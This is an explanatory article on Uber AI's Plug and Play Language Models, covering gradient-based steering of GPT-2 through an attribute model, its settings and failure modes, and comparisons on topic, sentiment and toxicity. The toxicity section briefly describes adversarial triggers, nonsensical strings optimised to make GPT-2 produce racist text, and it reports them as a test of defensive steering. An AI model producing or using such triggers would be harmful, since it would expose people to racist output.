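# Plug and Play Language Models: Uber AI Labs' 2019 method for steering generated text

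## Why language models were hard to steer in 2019, and the idea behind PPLM

A Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) is a way of controlling what a large pretrained language model writes about, and in what tone, without retraining it. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, most of them at Uber AI, introduced the method in the 2019 paper *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM adds a much smaller component that scores text for a desired attribute, such as being about science or having a negative tone. During generation, PPLM uses that score to adjust the large model's internal state.

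One of the paper's examples starts with the words "The potato". Without steering, the model continued with "and cauliflower are both in season to make combo breads" and ended up suggesting garlic mashed potatoes. When PPLM pushed towards negative sentiment, the text called the potato "a pretty bad idea" that can make people fat, wreck their immune systems and even kill them. When it pushed towards science, the text described the potato's reputation as a nutritious food since the mid-1800s, then mentioned recent reports of harm and researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The model made up these claims about potatoes. The only guidance in the science case was a list of science words. The passage contains "research", which was on the list, but also "health", which wasn't, so the method was doing more than inserting listed words.

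### One token at a time

The model in these examples was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The base model, meaning the pretrained model that PPLM steers, was the version with 345 million parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed.

GPT-2 works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text x with n tokens is therefore a product of n predictions:

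p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The same probabilities are used to calculate perplexity, the field's usual automatic measure of fluency. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, although dull and repetitive text can also score low.

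Training adjusted GPT-2's weights to give real web text high probability. That text was not labelled by topic or mood, so the model had no input for setting either, and a user could choose only the opening words. Uber's article on the method, *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), gives the opening "The food is awful", which GPT-2 continued with rude staff and disgusting food. The continuation is sensible, but a user might want the passage to turn favourable after those words. Asking for this would not work, because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions and would treat the request as more text to continue. PPLM did produce a favourable turn from the same opening: "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!"

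### What the alternatives cost

Developers could change the weights. Fine-tuning means continuing a pretrained model's training on new material, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Paid labellers read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. Those choices trained a reward model, a network that takes a text and returns a single score, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to earn higher scores. The quantity it maximised was

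R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where x is the passage, y the continuation, r the reward model's score, ρ the original model and π the model in training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original, and β sets how heavy it is. Without a constraint of this kind, training drives the model towards incoherent text that happens to score well.

With 5,000 comparisons per style, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. But training also took two million practice episodes and produced one model with one style. A developer who wanted a different style or topic, such as gloom or military history, had to start again with new labels. Summarising news articles and online posts took 60,000 comparisons. The labels were also noisy. When the researchers themselves chose among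 four continuations, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

Salesforce Research built the control in from the beginning. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a new model of 1.63 billion parameters on text that carried a control code at the front, a label taken from where the text came from: Wikipedia, product reviews, a particular Reddit forum. The model learned to predict each token from the preceding text and the code c together, which changes the product above to

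p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, CTRL wrote a passage with a scream and a weeping spider. Given the same opening and the code for reviews, it wrote one with a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0.

Training CTRL took 140 gigabytes of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips. Salesforce published the trained model, so users did not have to train it themselves, but they had to work with its roughly 50 codes. When Dathathri and colleagues later looked for codes to match their own seven test topics, they found five, with Christianity standing in for religion, and none for the military or space. Users had some flexibility beyond the codes, because some of CTRL's training text began with a web address, and they could type an invented address to suggest a subject or a date. Controlling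 a property that no label in the training data had captured still required more training.

Weighted decoding was much cheaper. It leaves the model alone and changes the scores at the moment of choosing the next word. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, who credit the general technique to Ghazvininejad and colleagues' work of 2017, studied it in a chatbot. In simplified form, each candidate word w receives

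score(w) = log p(w | text so far) + λ₁f₁(w) + λ₂f₂(w) + …

Each f is a feature of the word, for instance 1 if it appears on a list and 0 if not, and each λ is a weight the user sets. To get more questions out of the chatbot, the researchers raised the scores of the question mark and of words such as "how" and "who". This sometimes produced questions and sometimes produced output like "What???????" A negative weight, meant to discourage questions, also discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". Another feature rewarded words close in meaning to what the other speaker had just said. When asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot mentioned Starbucks at a moderate weight and listed drinks at a high one.

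Weighted decoding gives a bonus to single words, but tone and topic belong to whole passages. For comparison, the PPLM paper built a version that multiplied the probability of every word on a topic list by eleven before rescaling. It gave no bonus to related words missing from the list.

### A small judge and a large writer

PPLM's starting point is a piece of elementary probability. Write a for the attribute. The user wants texts drawn from p(x | a), the distribution of texts that have the attribute, whereas the base model supplies only p(x), the distribution of texts in general. Bayes' rule connects them:

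p(x | a) = p(a | x) × p(x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text, so it does not affect which texts come out ahead, and the rule shortens to

p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) × p(x)

The new term, p(a | x), is the probability that a given text x has the attribute a. Anything that computes this probability is called an attribute model, and it doesn't need to be able to generate text.

To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose that after "The potato" the base model gives a sentence about recipes a probability of 0.008 and a sentence about laboratory findings 0.001. A classifier that scores how likely each sentence is to be about science gives them 0.01 and 0.9. The products are 0.00008 and 0.0009, so the laboratory sentence goes from being one-eighth as likely as the recipe sentence to about eleven times as likely. A third candidate, "research research research", might get 0.99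 from the classifier, but if the base model gives it a probability of one in a billion, its product is still far smaller than the other two. Both factors are necessary. Uber's article reports that optimising for positivity alone can produce strings such as "great great great great great".

PPLM relies on judging text being easier than writing it. Most people can tell a warm review from a cold one, but far fewer can write either well. PPLM could therefore judge text with a very small model, either a list of topic words, which needs no training, or a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with the base model's 345 million. The classifier can be this small partly because it scores the activations that GPT-2 computes while processing a text, so GPT-2 has already done most of the processing.

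Drawing texts directly from the formula is impractical. A continuation of only 20 tokens has 50,257²⁰ possible forms, about 10⁹⁴, which is too many for any computer to score. A simpler method is to generate texts with the base model until one passes the judge. If a share q of unsteered texts has the attribute, this takes 1/q attempts on average. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, human raters found 24.4% of unsteered GPT-2 passages to be about science, 5.19% about religion and 4.44% about the military. At those rates, it would take an average of about 4 attempts to get a science passage, 19 for religion and 23 for the military. A 95% chance of getting at least one military passage would require 66 attempts.

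That many attempts would be tedious but feasible, and Uber's comparison with monkeys typing Shakespeare exaggerates the difficulty for broad topics like these. Far more attempts are needed when the attribute is rare or the user wants several at once. If military and religious content occurred independently, a passage with both would take about 434 attempts, and adding a third requirement that one text in twenty meets would raise the figure above 8,000. An opening that leads away from the desired content would raise it further. Rejected texts don't help later attempts, because a yes-or-no check doesn't show what would have brought them closer to passing.

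For each number in a computation, the gradient of a score shows how fast the score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. If the attribute model is differentiable, meaning that its score varies smoothly with its inputs, one backward pass through the network gives the direction in which to move the base model's activations to make the text more likely to have the attribute. PPLM takes small steps in that direction before it draws each token.

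### The same idea in images

The name and the approach come from work on pictures. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, joined a generator, a network that produces images, to a replaceable "condition" network that tells it what to draw. The second network could be an ordinary image classifier. Their target was the same product, with an image for x and a class such as "volcano" in place of the attribute, and they approached it by repeatedly revising one image:

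x_new = x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + noise

The first gradient makes the image look more like a natural image of any kind. The second raises the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen class y, and the noise adds variety. The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ set the balance between the two gradients. If ε₁ is zero, the procedure tends to produce "fooling" images, which a classifier labels with confidence but a person cannot recognise. These are the visual equivalent of the text "great great great".

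Replacing the classifier changed what the generator could draw. In a predecessor of the system, a generator trained on ImageNet produced ballrooms and jail cells, without retraining, once the researchers attached a classifier trained on photographs of places. Nguyen and colleagues expected the approach to carry over to other kinds of data. Jason Yosinski, one of the five authors, was later a senior author of the PPLM paper.

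A gradient step can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't adjust a word in the same way, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "potato" to "research". PPLM instead changes the model's activations, which are continuous. The better versions of the image system had already done something similar by revising a compressed internal code instead of the pixels. Both methods borrow loosely from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a statistical procedure for drawing samples by following gradients with added noise. Neither carries out the full algorithm, and PPLM's texts only approximate the distribution in the formula.

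### The lab and the paper

Most of the image work took place at Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought to create its AI lab. Holden (2016) announced the purchase in *Founding Uber AI Labs* on 5 December 2016. The start-up's 15 members formed the lab's initial core, and its founding chief executive, the psychologist Gary Marcus, became the lab's director. PPLM's two first authors, Sumanth Dathathri of Caltech and Andrea Madotto of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, interned at the lab in the summer of 2019; Yosinski and Rosanne Liu were the senior authors. *Plug and Play Language Models* went online on 4 December 2019. Uber published its article the next day, along with the code and a public demo made with Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers software library. Dathathri and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference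 on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, in the last week of April 2020.

On 18 May 2020, Uber announced 3,000 layoffs, on top of 3,700 earlier that month, and shut AI Labs as part of the cuts (Abril, 2020, *Uber's new plan*). The company had lost $8.5 billion in 2019, the pandemic had cut its rides business by 80% in April, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wanted to focus on rides and deliveries.

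## How PPLM steers each token

PPLM repeats the same loop for every token it adds. Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the user wants science:

1. GPT-2 processes the text and computes a probability for every possible next token (the forward pass).
2. The attribute model computes a score for science.
3. A backward pass calculates the gradient of that score for the activations that PPLM is allowed to alter.
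4. PPLM shifts those activations a short distance in the direction that raises the score. It goes through steps 1 to 4 between 3 and 10 times.
5. GPT-2 makes a new prediction from the shifted activations.
6. PPLM blends this prediction with the unsteered one, to protect fluency, and draws a token.

The loop then starts again with the longer text.

### Which activations change

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network of stacked layers in which each token takes in information from the tokens before it. In every layer the model computes a key and a value for each token, both of them lists of numbers. When a new token arrives, the model compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the closeness of each match determines how much of the matching value flows into the new token's activations. Software stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at every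 step. *Plug and Play Language Models* writes this as

oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where LM is the base model, xₜ is the latest token and Hₜ holds the keys and values that all the layers have stored so far. From the output activations oₜ₊₁, a fixed final layer computes pₜ₊₁, the probabilities of the next token.

Earlier text can influence the next prediction only through Hₜ, the stored keys and values, so PPLM changes only Hₜ. The words "The potato" and the model's weights stay the same, but GPT-2 now predicts as it would after a slightly more scientific opening. The paper describes the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". They accumulate because the altered keys and values carry over to the next token, where PPLM may alter them again.

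The total change for one token, ΔHₜ, starts at zero. Each round of the loop updates it by the paper's equation 3:

ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α × ∇log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) / ‖∇log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)‖^γ

The arrow means "replace with". The term p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) is the attribute model's score when GPT-2 runs on the altered keys and values, and ∇ is the gradient of that score's logarithm with respect to ΔHₜ. The double bars mean the gradient's length, which PPLM calculates separately for each layer. The step size α sets the strength of the steering, and at α = 0 PPLM predicts the same as plain GPT-2.

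The exponent γ controls how the gradient's length affects the size of each step. With γ = 1, the setting for classifiers, every step has length α in each layer, so ten steps of 0.03 can move a layer's stored keys and values by at most 0.3 per token. With γ = 1.5, the setting for word lists, dividing by the current gradient's length would make steps longer where the gradient is shorter. PPLM corrects for this with a different divisor, described below under repetition.

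### Scoring with a word list

For topics, the attribute model is a list of words w₁ to wₖ. Its score is the logarithm of their combined probability as the next token (equation 4):

log p(a | x) = log (pₜ₊₁[w₁] + pₜ₊₁[w₂] + … + pₜ₊₁[wₖ])

The science list has 48 words, from "astronomy" to "weigh", and the space list has 18. The score measures only the chance that the next token is on the list, so it is a rough estimate of the probability that a text is about science. Steering by this score still affects unlisted words, because all of GPT-2's predictions depend on the same keys and values, and a change that favours "laws" also favours words that tend to appear near it. When the researchers steered "The issue focused" towards science, the text included "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", its first listed word.

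Uber AI's *run pplm* program drops any listed word that GPT-2 splits into two or more tokens. These words don't affect the score, and the program doesn't warn the user that it dropped them.

Equation 4 also favours common words. Its gradient pushes each listed word in proportion to the word's current probability, so if "data" is a hundred times as likely as "fossil", it gets a hundred times the push. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), an independent re-examination of the method, reported that with a list of 50 machine-learning terms, the text drifted towards "feature" and "dataset", the most common words on the list. A deliberately mixed list of "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance" produced text mostly about sport. Multiplying each word's probability by a weight inside the sum, with larger weights for rarer words, brought the text closer to technical subjects. However,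 the user has to choose those weights, which is less convenient than supplying a plain list.

### Scoring with a classifier

Word lists suit topics better than tone, since a review can be scathing without using any particular word. For sentiment, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier. Its input is 1,024 numbers, which are GPT-2's output activations averaged over all the tokens in a text. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers and adds a constant, so it has 1,025 parameters per class.

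The researchers trained the sentiment classifier on SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences in five classes from very negative to very positive. With five classes, the classifier has about 5,000 parameters. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed during this training. To steer away from toxic text, they trained a similar classifier on labelled internet comments and followed its gradient in the opposite direction.

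A classifier this small can have mediocre accuracy. In *Taming the Beast* (2021), Madotto, the PPLM paper's second author, trained the same kind of layer on DialoGPT, a chatbot model built from Reddit conversations. On unseen SST-5 sentences, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 47 out of 100, against 55.5 for the best system then known. On news topics, it scored much higher, at about 91 against 95. For steering, though, a useful direction from the classifier matters more than a correct label for every sentence.

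The classifier scores the activations of tokens already in the text, but PPLM has to calculate how the next token would affect that score before that token is chosen. The calculation needs a gradient, and a random draw between separate words doesn't have one, so PPLM feeds the whole predicted distribution back into GPT-2 as if it were a single token.

This works because GPT-2 represents each input token as a list of numbers, its embedding. If the prediction is 60% "delicious" and 40% "cold", PPLM adds 0.6 times the embedding of "delicious" to 0.4 times the embedding of "cold". The blend matches no real word, but it changes smoothly as the probabilities change. GPT-2 processes it and produces one more set of output activations, oₜ₊₂, which the classifier f scores together with the earlier ones (equation 5):

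log p(a | x) = log f(o₁, …, oₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₂)

The result is a biased estimate, since GPT-2's response to an average of two words isn't the average of its responses to each. The researchers considered two established ways of handling random choices, REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick, but expected both to slow the optimisation. They also decided against searching for the single best-scoring token, because that would have made the texts less varied. Even with the blend, PPLM looks only one token ahead, so it can favour "delicious" over "cold" but can't plan a sentence that starts with a complaint and ends in praise.

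### Several attributes at once

To combine attributes, PPLM adds their log scores before calculating the gradient. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so this treats the attributes as independent given the text. Two word lists work better as separate terms than as one merged list, which would push mostly toward the more common topic. Separate logarithms give the two topics roughly equal pushes while both are still rare.

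The results were inventive and often incoherent. When PPLM combined word lists for computers and fantasy with a clickbait classifier, a text that began with pizza became an advertisement for "Pizza-Pocalypse", a game about a giant robot with a zombie virus. When it combined winter, politics, kitchen and positive sentiment, the text opened with Vladimir Putin signing a law on oil companies and moved abruptly to the pleasures of frozen food, covering the topics in turn without connecting them. Uber AI's program prints a warning that combining a word list with a classifier "is not optimized".

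### Keeping the text fluent

Equation 3 alone would raise the attribute score however bad the prose became, so PPLM keeps the steered predictions close to GPT-2's original ones in two ways. This requires the unsteered distribution p for the same text, which PPLM gets by running GPT-2 with its keys and values unaltered. The steered distribution is p̃.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p̃ has moved from p:

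KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ p̃(w) log [p̃(w) / p(w)]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows quickly when p̃ favours tokens that p makes very unlikely. PPLM subtracts 0.01 times the sum from the attribute score before taking the gradient, so each step also pulls the text somewhat back towards ordinary text.

After the last update, PPLM mixes the two distributions through a weighted geometric mean:

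final probability of w = p̃(w)^γgm × p(w)^(1−γgm) / β

The exponent γgm is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. A value of 1 uses only the steered distribution, and a value of 0 uses only the original. The factor β rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The following numbers are invented. After "The potato", unsteered GPT-2 gives the science words a combined probability of 0.02, so the attribute score is log 0.02 = −3.91. Three updates raise the combined probability to 0.20 and the score to −1.61. Assume that all the science words rose by the same factor and that all other tokens fell by the same factor, from a total of 0.98 to 0.80. With an exponent of 0.9, the mixture is

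science words: 0.20^0.9 × 0.02^0.1 ≈ 0.159

all other tokens: 0.80^0.9 × 0.98^0.1 ≈ 0.816

These add up to 0.975, and dividing by that total gives the science words a final probability of about 0.163. The mixing removes about a fifth of the increase. With an exponent of 0.8, the final probability would be about 0.13.

The KL penalty has much less effect in this example. The divergence is about 0.30, so at a weight of 0.01 the penalty subtracts only 0.003 from a score that rose by 2.30. It has no effect on the first of the three updates, because the two distributions are still identical. Most of the restraint therefore comes from taking only a few short steps and from the mixing.

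The geometric mean most heavily penalizes tokens that make no sense in context. If steering gave a probability of 0.50 to a token that GPT-2 had rated at one in a billion, an ordinary weighted average would leave it at 0.45, but the geometric mean would cut it to about 0.11. In their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues then sampled from only the ten most probable tokens, which excluded the many unlikely ones.

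PPLM can also use the attribute model on finished texts. In the topic and sentiment tests, it generated ten texts from each opening and ranked them by attribute score. Before ranking, it discarded repetitive texts, which would often rank highly on attribute score alone. To measure repetition, it counted the distinct words, pairs and triples in each text, divided each count by the text's length and averaged the three results. "Science" followed by five repeats of "experiment" has two of each in a length of six, so it scores 0.33, far below the threshold of 0.85 for topics.

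The main settings in the 2019 experiments were:

| Setting | Topic word lists | Sentiment classifier | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent γ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing exponent γgm | 0.9 (religion 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Positions changed | last 5 | all | all |
| Texts per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 |
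| Repetition threshold | 0.85 | 0.9 | none |

### When the steering is too strong

The paper shows the effect of the step size by steering continuations of "The potato" towards science at nine step sizes, with everything else unchanged. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the text reads like an encyclopedia entry on a vegetable. At 0.01 it mentions researchers from Johns Hopkins, and at 0.02 a genetics study. At 0.05 it begins with a potato chip "enjoyed in the laboratory experiment" and soon breaks down into "experiment experiment experiment". At 0.1 the repetition starts within a few words.

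The word-list score encourages this failure because it rewards a listed word at every step, however many times the word has already appeared. Language models also tend to repeat themselves, so one use of "experiment" can make another more likely, and PPLM pushes hardest on whichever listed word is already most probable.

No single step size marks the limit. Another science text about potatoes collapsed at 0.03, a strength that had given readable prose in the series above. Users can't always stay well below it either, because the researchers needed 0.02 or 0.03 for unlikely pairings such as a potato and the military. They used three remedies:

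- **Stopping early.** PPLM updates the keys and values for the first 20 tokens only and then leaves GPT-2 to continue. The text that had collapsed at 0.03 went on instead to describe a "chip experiment" that measured how food turns into a drug, which was nonsense but grammatical.
- **Changing only recent positions.** With word lists, PPLM alters the keys and values of the last five tokens, so it changes each one at most five times. This gave more fluent passages and took less computation.
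- **Adaptive normalisation.** PPLM divides by the largest gradient length so far in the text instead of the current one. If the current length is 1 and the largest was 4, then with γ = 1.5 the step shrinks to an eighth of its former size. The aim is for a listed word to appear at least once in the passage without appearing at every step.

In the instructions for the *PPLM* code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues also suggest a smaller step size, a stronger KL penalty or a lower mixing exponent.

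These settings interact. An ICLR Blog Track post tested 400 random combinations on 31 pairs of openings and word lists, generating five 20-token texts for each pair. Higher values of all four settings tested, including the step size, went with lower perplexity, but a larger step size and a higher mixing exponent also went with more repetition. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so tuning PPLM for perplexity alone would produce worse prose. With DialoGPT, Madotto found that responses lost fluency once both the step size and the number of updates passed a certain level. The usable range was narrower for negative responses than for positive ones.

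### An approximation to sampling

A true sampler for the product p(a | x) × p(x) would produce each text with a frequency proportional to that product. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which loosely inspired PPLM, achieves this over a long run by using random noise and an acceptance test, both of which equation 3 lacks. The noise in every gradient step makes the algorithm explore the whole region of likely results instead of climbing to the nearest peak. The acceptance test compares the new position with the old one and sometimes rejects the move, which corrects the errors that come from taking steps of finite length. The test needs only the difference between the two positions' log probabilities, as *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) points out, so the unknown denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out.

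Nguyen and colleagues' image system had already dropped the acceptance test but kept the noise. PPLM uses neither, so for a given text and settings its keys and values always change in the same way, and all the randomness comes from drawing tokens. PPLM also never revises a token after drawing it, whereas the image system reworked the whole picture at every step. The user can adjust the steering strength, so the share of steered texts that mention religion, for example, depends on the settings as much as on any probability in the formula.

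Adding noise alone would not have made PPLM exact. MuCoLa, a later method introduced in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), adds noise at each step. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) calculated MuCoLa's long-run behaviour exactly on a toy language model. The method came close to the intended distribution at some step sizes, but never matched it exactly.

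## What tests found on topic, sentiment and toxicity

PPLM steers GPT-2 and reranks the results, keeping the highest-scoring of several texts. To separate the two effects, Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2: one with neither steering nor reranking, one with reranking only, one with steering only, and one with both. Each version produced 420 passages for the topic test, from 20 openings such as "In summary", and 90 for the sentiment test, from 15 openings such as "The potato".

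Nine paid annotators read the passages in pairs without knowing which version had produced them. They chose the passage that better showed the attribute, or answered "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. The annotators also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
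| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranked only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered and reranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Steering alone raised the share of passages that were on topic by about 36 percentage points, compared with 5 for reranking, and lowered fluency by about 0.2 points. Success varied widely by topic. With both techniques, 69% of the politics passages were on topic but only 27% of the military ones.

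### Sentiment was harder to steer

For sentiment, steering alone did no better on average than reranking alone, and the text read much worse. Annotators judged 34.8% of unsteered passages negative in the negative test, but only 3.7% positive in the positive test. Reranking raised these figures to 54.8% and 28.1%, and steering raised them to 37.8% and 41.5%. Steering therefore did better than reranking only where GPT-2 rarely produced the target tone by itself. Results for a third classifier, for clickbait, fit this pattern. Of the unsteered passages, 36.3% already qualified as clickbait. Reranking raised the share to 48.9%, and steering lowered it to 33.3%.

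Good results were also easier to get by reranking in the sentiment test, where the researchers kept the best of ten texts, than in the topic test, where they kept the best three.

Combining steering with reranking worked best for all three kinds of attribute, probably because steering produces more candidates with the attribute and reranking then discards the bad ones. The filter for repetitive text, applied only to the reranked versions, may explain part of the recovery in fluency from 2.79 to 3.29. Perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency. It was 41.8 for steered-only sentiment passages and 42.1 for unsteered ones, although annotators could easily tell them apart.

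### Comparison with trained models

Dathathri and colleagues then compared the full version of PPLM, with steering and reranking, to other methods. CTRL, a Salesforce model trained with control codes, performed about as well. On the five topics for which CTRL had a code, 50% of its passages were on topic, compared with 56% for PPLM. With only 100 CTRL passages, that gap could easily be due to chance. On sentiment, CTRL led by 76.7% to 70.0%, or 23 passages out of 30 to PPLM's 21. CTRL wrote one passage per opening, while PPLM could choose among ten.

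Weighted decoding, which directly raises the probabilities of suitable words, reached 35.7% on topics, compared with 47.8% for PPLM, though it did better than PPLM on legal and military text. It had no visible effect on sentiment, scoring 18.9%, about the same as unsteered GPT-2, compared with 61.1% for PPLM. PPLM's score on the same task was 73.7% in the table, so annotators' judgments evidently depended in part on the other passage they were shown.

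PPLM's largest lead was over the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences for positive text. In the paper's main table, human annotators' scores for sentiment accuracy are 84.4% for PPLM and 13.3% for the tuned model. The supplement lists 26.7% for the tuned model. The main table's figure is half that, apparently because it averages in a zero for negative sentiment, which the model never attempted, so 26.7% is the fairer number. Even that may understate the model's accuracy. An automatic classifier trained on film reviews judged 77.8% of its passages to have the right sentiment, close to PPLM's 78.8%, and the paper does not explain why the annotators disagreed so strongly.

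Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, found a much weaker effect on sentiment when they compared PPLM with their own method. They used a larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and openings that it continued positively about half the time. When PPLM steered towards positive sentiment, an automatic classifier judged 52.7% of the continuations positive, against 50.0% without steering. With CTRL, the share was 61.8%. Steering PPLM towards negative sentiment worked better, cutting the positive share to 39.1%.

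Steering made the text far less fluent. Average perplexity rose from 29 to 142 for positive steering and 182 for negative, which Liu and colleagues attributed to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity. They didn't rerank, so the fair comparison is with the steered-only version in the original tests. In those tests, an automatic classifier found the right sentiment in 64.4% of passages with steering and 52.2% without. In Liu and colleagues' test, the averages over both directions were about 57% and 50%.

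Poor settings may account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues did not search for good sentiment settings because PPLM takes so much computation to run. They list only one set of PPLM settings, which they chose for toxicity and which has a step size of 0.20. If they also used it for sentiment, the step size was almost seven times the original 0.03.

### Adversarial triggers and ordinary openings

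Dathathri and colleagues tested steering away from toxicity without reranking and asked four volunteers to label passages as toxic or not.

Ten of their openings were adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings that Eric Wallace and colleagues had optimised with a search program to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The researchers generated 50 passages from each trigger with steering and 50 without. Steering reduced the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%. The rates for individual triggers ranged from 48% to 82% without steering, and none exceeded 12% with it.

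The results were much less clear on three ordinary openings, each just the name of an ethnic or religious group. Toxic passages fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, but chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time. For one group, the count rose from 4 to 5 out of 50. The test was too small to establish whether steering reduced toxicity on these openings. Even if steering halved a toxicity rate of 10%, a test of this size would detect the change only about half the time.

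Triggers may also be unusually easy to disrupt. The search fits each string closely to GPT-2's computations, so almost any change to the stored keys and values might weaken its effect, even a change not aimed at reducing toxicity. A comparison with random changes of the same size would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Two independent tests that disagree

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a much larger test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from ordinary web text. They cut 100,000 sentences in half and used each first half as a prompt. Models then generated continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The main measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic.

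For non-toxic prompts, this chance was 0.47 with unsteered GPT-2 and 0.17 with PPLM. For toxic prompts, it fell from 0.87 to 0.49. PPLM had the lowest scores of all the methods tested. Further training on non-toxic text was slightly worse, scoring 0.22 on the non-toxic prompts. A filter that blocked a list of offensive words scored 0.42.

Liu and colleagues took non-toxic prompts from the same collection a year later and found practically no effect: 0.520 without steering and 0.518 with PPLM. The two tests differed in many respects:

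| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of toxic text, unsteered | 0.47 | 0.520 |
| Chance of toxic text, PPLM | 0.17 | 0.518 |
| Model steered by PPLM | GPT-2 medium, as in the original paper | GPT-2 large |
| Toxicity classifier | The one released with PPLM | Retrained for the larger model |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Tokens PPLM could draw | The ten most probable | The most probable, up to 90% of total probability |
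| Continuations per prompt, PPLM | 10 | 25 |
| Continuations per prompt, unsteered | 25 | 25 |
| Prompts for PPLM | 10,000, toxic and non-toxic | 1,000, all non-toxic |

The difference in model size matters little to the first result. The unsteered model in that study was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but Gehman and colleagues also measured unsteered GPT-2 medium and again got 0.47.

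The number of continuations matters much more. One toxic continuation is enough to count against a prompt, so 25 attempts give a higher score than 10. Gehman and colleagues mention no correction for this. Suppose that every continuation of every non-toxic prompt had the same probability p of being toxic. The unsteered score then gives

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.47, so p ≈ 0.025

and with ten continuations the score would be

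1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

If every prompt were equally risky, the ten-continuation score would be 0.22, not far above PPLM's 0.17. In reality some prompts are riskier than others, which makes the score higher. If 47% of prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the score would be 0.47 for any number of continuations. PPLM's 0.17 should therefore be compared with a score between 0.22 and 0.47, so steering's advantage could be anywhere from 5 to 30 points.

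The study's results for unprompted text are easier to interpret because every text starts from the same blank opening, so the assumption of equal risk holds. Unsteered GPT-2 medium scored 0.45 over 25 texts, which corresponds to about 0.21 over ten. PPLM scored 0.05.

Some of that gap could still come from differences in how tokens were sampled. PPLM was limited to the ten most probable tokens, which may have excluded rare offensive words by itself. The unsteered models drew from a pool that held 90% of the total probability, which can include many more tokens. Gehman and colleagues did not run unsteered GPT-2 with the ten-token limit.

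These differences could shrink the first study's result, but they don't explain why the second study found no effect. The second study's margin of error was only about 3 percentage points, and its step size was ten times larger, which should have made the steering stronger. PPLM was clearly changing the text, since perplexity rose from 25 to 33. The retrained classifier may have given a poor direction, or the large steps may have overshot. Liu and colleagues chose the step size by trying five values on 20 prompts, too few to compare toxicity rates reliably. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

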